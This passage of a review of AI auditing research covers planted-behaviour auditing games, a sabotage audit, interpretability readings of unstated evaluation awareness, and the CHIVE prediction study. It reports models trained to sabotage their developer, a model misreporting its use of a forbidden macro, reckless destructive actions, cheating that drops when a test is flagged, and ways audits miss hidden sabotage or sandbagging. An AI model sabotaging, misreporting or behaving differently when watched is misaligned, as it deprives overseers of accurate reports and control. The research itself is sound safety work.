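Asking the model helped most when the model told the truth and slightly hurt when it didn't. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped in all three conditions. A simpler gradient-based method of the same type also gave consistent but smaller gains. SAEs, the logit lens and a technique for tracing the model's circuits gave no reliable benefit.

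Zhong and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful tools mostly show which facts the model is representing, while the successful ones show which facts it uses. AuditBench tested no tools of the successful type, which may partly explain its weak results for internal tools. However, in tests on two-billion-parameter models with very simple rules, relevance patching added less than five points over no tool when the explanation was missing or false. In Anthropic's work on CHIVE, a pipeline that edits prompts to discover what drives a model's behavior, no predictor with interpretability tools outperformed one that saw only the transcript.

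All these comparisons assume that the planted models resemble models somebody might deploy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that Pando's training had damaged its models. In a sample of 80 models without explanation training, chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Training models to answer only "yes" or "no" can also leave them unable to explain their answers, which weakens the behavioral baseline for reasons unrelated to concealment.

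Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules using DPO, the preference-based method from the Llama replication. This restored much of the general ability the models had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most ability, so the earlier loss may partly explain its poor results in Pando.

The researchers then built their own model organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, with biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up. One bias leads the model to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, another to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third to choose low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited each of 163 versions three times, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Honesty steering, an SAE and a relative of the logit lens all helped on the race bias, but steering lowered the score by 0.21 points on the age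 bias. The agent did best with behavioral methods alone on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

The relationship between how well a model kept its original abilities and what the logit lens's relative revealed also depended on the bias. Among the race-biased models, it revealed more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among the gender-biased models, it revealed less in those with better chat quality. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the preserved abilities caused the differences. But researchers can't assume that a tool would look better, or worse, on a more realistic model.

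## Audits of overt sabotage and of behavior nobody planted

Anthropic audits each new Claude model before release, partly to inform the release decision. Inside the company, Claude models write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents, so a model acting against Anthropic could tamper with its successors. A company risk report cites the audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to be doing this. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit would detect a model that was doing so.

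### Three saboteurs and two benign models

The test used three saboteurs and two benign models, all from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To make each saboteur, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a model to sabotage the company's work and plan the sabotage in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained a model on what remained, so that it committed sabotage without instructions. One saboteur was trained on examples of open destruction. The other two were trained on subtler examples, and one of these was also trained on synthetic documents that gave Claude a motive for sabotage. The benign models were the starting model itself and a copy trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

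The audit was entirely behavioral. Petri, the automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as in a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 sandwiching study and judges transcripts in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all of them correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

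This game, unlike the 2025 game with human auditors, could have ended in a false accusation. A benign model had filed a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, which was some evidence against it. Bowman looked for other clear examples from that model and found none.

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the openly destructive saboteur. Petri scores every transcript, averages the scores for each model and writes an overall summary. For the two subtler saboteurs, the averages looked like those of the benign models and the summary did not report sabotage, even though the scores and summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged it. All five models also misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, and a few high-scoring transcripts barely move an average over thousands. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 and the rest averaged 2, the overall average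 would be 2.08. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have been enough to distinguish the saboteurs from the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the same comparison would also have made the two benign models look suspicious.

The result applies only to overt saboteurs. Anthropic had not trained these models to hide what they were doing from an auditor, and some of them stated their intentions in writing. In one transcript, a saboteur refused an improper request from a supposed employee, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might win it more autonomy for sabotage later. If the model had learned not to write such things down, the transcript would have counted in its favor.

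A saboteur could also do slightly worse work than it was capable of, so that each failure looked like an honest mistake. No single transcript would prove sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents make such comparisons effectively.

### Suspicion that a model does not state

A model that recognizes an audit can behave well until the audit ends. Auditors detect evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, mostly when the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which describe activations in words, to look for suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express.

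In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, its reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

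To measure how often this happened, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on each one. A grader model checked whether the descriptions referred to a test, and the researchers counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 did. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions that two of them graded by hand.

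The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The researchers ran the same measurement on 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It flagged two of them (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true background rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a rate just above 5% means little by itself.

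Because nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers checked whether the readings changed when they varied something that should make the model more or less suspicious. The comparison between evaluations and real use was one such check.

Another check used steering. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and its activations on a matched ordinary prompt. Adding this difference while the model worked raised the NLA's readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned its suspicion. This check is fairly easy to pass, because the NLA was reading the same activations that the researchers had altered and may have detected only the alteration.

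They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. This evidence is statistically weaker but more convincing as a test of the NLA, because nobody had altered the activations.

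The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and contrary to the general pattern, the NLA readings there were lower than the spoken rate. Part of the reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, so they often missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such passages didn't mention a test either, which sampling can't explain. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

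The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each description independently has a probability *p* of mentioning a test, a transcript counts as aware with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and about 39% when *p* is 1%. Sampling more tokens would raise the rate without any change in the model, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

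They also acknowledge that asking the model afterward whether the transcript came from an evaluation might work. They prefer the NLA because asking prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model could lie. These reasons are sensible, but the study doesn't compare the two methods. It shows that internal readings can reveal suspicion the model doesn't volunteer, but not that auditors need those readings to detect it.

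Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also found that Opus 4.6 often recognized evaluations without disclosing it. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. As models get better at recognizing tests, counting the transcripts that show awareness becomes less useful for telling realistic tests from unrealistic ones. Auditors also need to know whether suspecting a test changes the model's behavior.

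### Predicting what changes a behavior

That is a causal question, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether internal tools help answer questions of this kind about behavior that nobody planted. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline with four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
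2. Have an investigator model read the responses and flag unexpected behavior.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in various ways, sample 30 new responses each time, and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the target was Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, which was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 give values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so Gemma had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

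In the prediction test, an agent reads the transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15, and they excluded edits with effects in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying.

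Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The score is the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would earn 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
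| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but it found no improvement.

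The researchers' explanation is that each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behavior, and the tools' outputs usually included both but not the link between them. The feature and the behavior were usually already visible in the transcript. The NLA outputs that the agent chose to read explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

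The NLA's output was sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described the model as producing examples of famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The agent had slightly favored the right answer when it had only the transcript.

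More generally, the tools made agents more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. An agent that finds no mention of a cause in the tool's output may take this as evidence that there isn't one.

The same kinds of tools had done better in some auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the behaviors in those games were planted. A planted objective can show up in a model's activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the model is writing a recipe for salad dressing. A natural behavior usually comes from a detail of the prompt, which doesn't stand out in the activations because it belongs in the conversation. Success in an auditing game may therefore not carry over to production models.

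Researchers often defend internal tools as a source of explanations that other methods can test. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

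Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior and three others from the NLA study to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the study. For every behavior, each model named the cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the NLA, because people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who can consult a capable model will often already have the right hypothesis and need help choosing between hypotheses, which is what the prediction test measures.

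Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on CHIVE's experiments to predict how edits would change its own behavior. The training improved its predictions, and the model then scored about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's behavior just as well after training on the same data, so the improvement is not evidence that Qwen used special knowledge of its own internals.

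### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which describe the testing of each new model, include results from interpretability tools. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it knows these actions are transgressive. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

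The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model was told not to use macros in a task, but used one anyway and added a variable to its code asserting that it hadn't. Anybody comparing the code with the instructions could catch the false statement. The NLA's descriptions suggested a possible motive that the model never stated in the transcript, presenting the variable as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task.

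Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their negative result might not apply to cases like this. The behaviors in CHIVE are mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, while a plan to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation. Anyone who can sample from the model can check CHIVE's answers by running the edit, but Anthropic uses internal tools mainly when no such check exists. A sign that a model was representing concealment can be worth knowing even without proof that it caused anything, and only internal tools offer evidence about internal states.

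But claims about what a model believed often imply something about what it would otherwise have done. If an NLA suggests that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such causal claims are only suggestive, and that failing on simple, checkable behaviors is not encouraging for harder ones. Researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, when it may be recognizing a deception it never planned. Most case studies in system cards also don't report what a reader of the transcript alone would have concluded, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

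The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, relies on a causal judgment of this type. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the model's evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. If these tools have the same weakness as those in CHIVE, the judge may often have had to infer the connection. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

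In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It is tentative and comes from a single environment, but it suggests that an audit could make this model look more honest than it is.

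The experiment measures the effect of telling the model about a test. The model may already have been suspicious before it was told, and removing that suspicion is harder than adding to it. Auditors can try to make the scenario more realistic, or steer the model's activations away from evaluation awareness and see whether it behaves worse, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, argues that third parties need internal access for this purpose. CHIVE's negative result doesn't count against steering, because the agents in that test could read activations but not change them.
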